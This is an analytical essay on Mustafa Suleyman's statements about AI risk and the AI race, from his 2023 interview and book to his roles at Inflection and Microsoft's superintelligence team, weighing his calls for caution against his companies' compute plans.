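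It better fits something he said three years later. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity above 10%. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Suleyman dismissed the estimate as "not really a helpful frame". In the book he had written that even a slim chance of catastrophe "requires urgent attention". He may have meant only that nobody can calculate such a number, and in the same interview he said the industry must not create something it can't control. Still, calling the estimate unhelpful doesn't show that it is too high. The technology executives described in the book's first chapter, who dismissed Suleyman's own warning, had at least given reasons, such as that AI would create new jobs.

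### Inflection's training runs

Mitcham and Fuchs compare Suleyman to the people who created the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the weapons they had helped to make. The comparison is generous because the magazine's founders, unlike Suleyman, were not raising money to build a more powerful version of the technology they feared.

Suleyman's book calls for "buying time, slowing down", yet he expected Inflection to train a model within 18 months on perhaps 10 or 100 times the computing power behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Many of Wiblin's listeners noticed this and sent in the same question, and Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was helping to speed up the race he wished were not happening.

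Suleyman said he wasn't. He thought the main threat to the nation-state was the proliferation of power, meaning its spread to large numbers of people, and that the existence of a large model did not in itself spread power. He added that centralised power brought an equally bad threat, authoritarianism. This is a fair answer about the risk from Inflection's own model, which the company did not let other developers build on. But Wiblin had asked about the race, and other things Suleyman said in the interview suggest that the race speeds up proliferation. He expected freely available models to stay two to three years behind the best ones. He also said that, three years after GPT-3, developers could get similar abilities from models with about 2 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. If such models stay a roughly constant time behind the best ones, anyone who improves the best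 ones also brings forward the day when everybody has the same abilities.

His next answer was that others would build such models anyway. He said governments, companies and researchers all had overwhelming reasons to, and that "me not participating" would not make it any less likely. He was probably right, and his staying out may not have delayed the models much either, because advanced chips were scarce in 2023 and a competitor would have bought any that Inflection didn't. But every developer can reason the same way. If five companies would all prefer a slower race, and each decides that its own restraint would make no difference, all five will go as fast as they can.

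A commenter on Wiblin's Effective Altruism Forum post about the interview called this answer weak, because the race involved only a handful of companies. The commenter wrote that a chief executive who really wanted to minimise the risk of extinction would at least try to coordinate a slowdown among "these 4 or 5 actors" before giving up. The commenter was also surprised that Wiblin had not pressed Suleyman on proliferation. Wiblin replied that he had been short of time, and that he sometimes has to trust the audience to judge whether an answer is convincing.

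The point about coordination is a good one, particularly against an author who wants treaties between rival superpowers, because an agreement among five companies ought to be easier. It still wouldn't be easy, partly because competition law may forbid companies to agree on a slowdown without the government's consent, and partly because the companies don't believe one another. When Wiblin described Anthropic as reluctant to be the first to train a more powerful model, Suleyman said that wasn't true. He was just as sceptical of Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

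Suleyman's remedy was for companies to publish how much computing power they use. He told Wiblin that Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips training models and would have 22,000 by December. Companies would need figures like these to check that nobody was cheating on a slowdown, but Suleyman didn't propose a slowdown.

By these figures, he was also exaggerating the size of the coming run. An H100 can perform about a quadrillion operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in training. In six months, 22,000 of them would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the run would have been around seven times as large. A run a hundred times as large as GPT-4's would have occupied every chip for more than seven years. The last model Inflection announced under Suleyman used about 40% of GPT-4's computing power, by the company's account.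 The founder of a young company has an obvious motive to make its plans sound big, and in this case the exaggeration made him look more reckless than he was.

### A seat at the table

Suleyman's remaining defence was that people who build AI have influence. He said that Inflection's place at the White House that July let him put safety at the front of the discussion, and that people who care about safety have to build systems to prove that safe ones are possible.

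His own career is awkward evidence for this. He was well placed at DeepMind for about ten years and spent much of that time trying to bring in outside oversight. He and his co-founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Later he helped set up an external council of nine people, who could not block a technology and would see only what the company chose to show them. The council collapsed within about a week of its announcement, after a campaign against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then "got cold feet" about a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," Suleyman told Wiblin about external oversight.

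These efforts suggest he was sincere, because they would have restricted his own company and he made them years before he had a book to sell. But they also show how little a well-placed insider could achieve against his employer's wishes. The argument also doesn't justify any particular amount of computing power, since Inflection was represented at the White House before it had trained anything larger than GPT-4.

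When Wiblin asked how Inflection would help with the threats in the book, Suleyman said that most of them were for governments to deal with. The company had only 40 people, and beyond making its own product safe, it would contribute by arguing for regulation. That answer is modest and probably accurate, but it seems inconsistent with his first chapter, where he writes that the response has to begin "with my peers and me".

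### "A total conflict of interest"

Suleyman was franker about his interest when the conversation turned to open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. He had attacked "naive open source", arguing that if companies kept releasing every new generation, small groups and even individuals would end up with the powers of a state. He said it was good that Meta's Llama 2 was available, but he objected to releasing models trained with a hundred to ten thousand times as much computing power as the models of the day, although he expected developers to reach a thousand times within three years.

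He accepted that this was "not great coming from someone like me", since he had raised a lot of money and seemed to be reinforcing his own success. He still believed he was right, "even though it is a bit of a total conflict of interest", and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he didn't run an AI company and thought Suleyman was right.

Wiblin's reply is a good way to deal with someone who has a commercial interest, because an argument that persuades people with nothing to gain doesn't depend on that person's honesty. The conflict of interest would matter more if governments acted on the argument. Outsiders can easily assess a general worry about powerful free models, but a company that sells closed models could quietly benefit from the details of a rule, such as how large a model has to be before nobody may publish it.

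### From Inflection to Microsoft

Suleyman left Inflection for Microsoft six months after the book came out. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that Suleyman would lead Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and urged them to build products "loved by end-users" (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Bass (2024) reported the same day in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* that Microsoft had also hired most of Inflection's staff.

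For the next year and a half, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept Microsoft out of AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" in an interview for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). After the two companies renegotiated, he announced on 6 November 2025 that he would lead a new superintelligence team.

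This didn't break a promise, because when Suleyman said in 2023 that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, he was describing one company's strategy. He told Wiblin that Inflection could be "extremely successful" without such work, so by his own account he gave up little by not pursuing it. Inflection was also the exception in his career. He writes in the book that DeepMind's founders wanted a system that would eventually outperform people at every kind of thinking.

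Suleyman's explanation for the new team is partly that Microsoft wanted to become self-sufficient in AI and was now free to. He also described the kind of superintelligence he had in mind, writing in his announcement that Microsoft was building "a practical technology explicitly designed only to serve humanity" and would avoid harm first and accelerate afterwards. This explains how his project is supposed to differ from the others, but not why a man who wanted to buy time should bring another very rich company into the race. In the same essay, he acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster than safer ones and called this a collective action problem, which a new competitor doesn't obviously reduce.

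Suleyman's answers that day about how fast to develop AI varied with the question. He told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, was "totally right, we should accelerate", within the limits of making sure that AI doesn't harm people. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". The statements are compatible because the first accepts limits on acceleration, but he has not said where those limits are.

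In March 2026 Microsoft gave Copilot to another executive and narrowed Suleyman's role to advanced models and superintelligence, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec*. His memo to staff, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission*, is plainly commercial, promising models that would improve Microsoft's products and make AI cheaper to run at "immense scale". By August the superintelligence team had a different leader, Ali Farhadi, whom Foley (2026) interviewed for *Microsoft 2.5* about the company's long-term mission of self-sufficiency. In September Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI and in charge of developing its models.

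Microsoft also has a commercial reason to be careful. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that 90% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, use its products, that they trust it because it has been careful, and that his vision of humanist superintelligence was part of staying that way. He may well believe all this, but his cautious words are no longer much evidence of sacrifice, because they help sell the product. It would be better evidence if Microsoft held back a profitable system while its rivals went ahead. He has said the company would do this, and called his pledge "kind of a novel position in the industry" (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025)).

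Suleyman eventually came to support part of what the forum commenter had asked for. "Now's the time for coordination," he told Herrera in an interview published in September 2026, on the day Microsoft released a code of conduct for its models. He said he and the heads of other companies had discussed safety and the pace of development for years, so the commenter may have been wrong to assume that nobody had tried. However, he used "coordination" to mean telling responsible third parties how capable a company's models are, which is closer to his 2023 call for openness about computing power than to a slowdown.

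Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further two days earlier by publishing a plan to slow AI development and committing Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Suleyman answered that companies had proposed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral party, define the work and decide when it would start. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman had hinted at.
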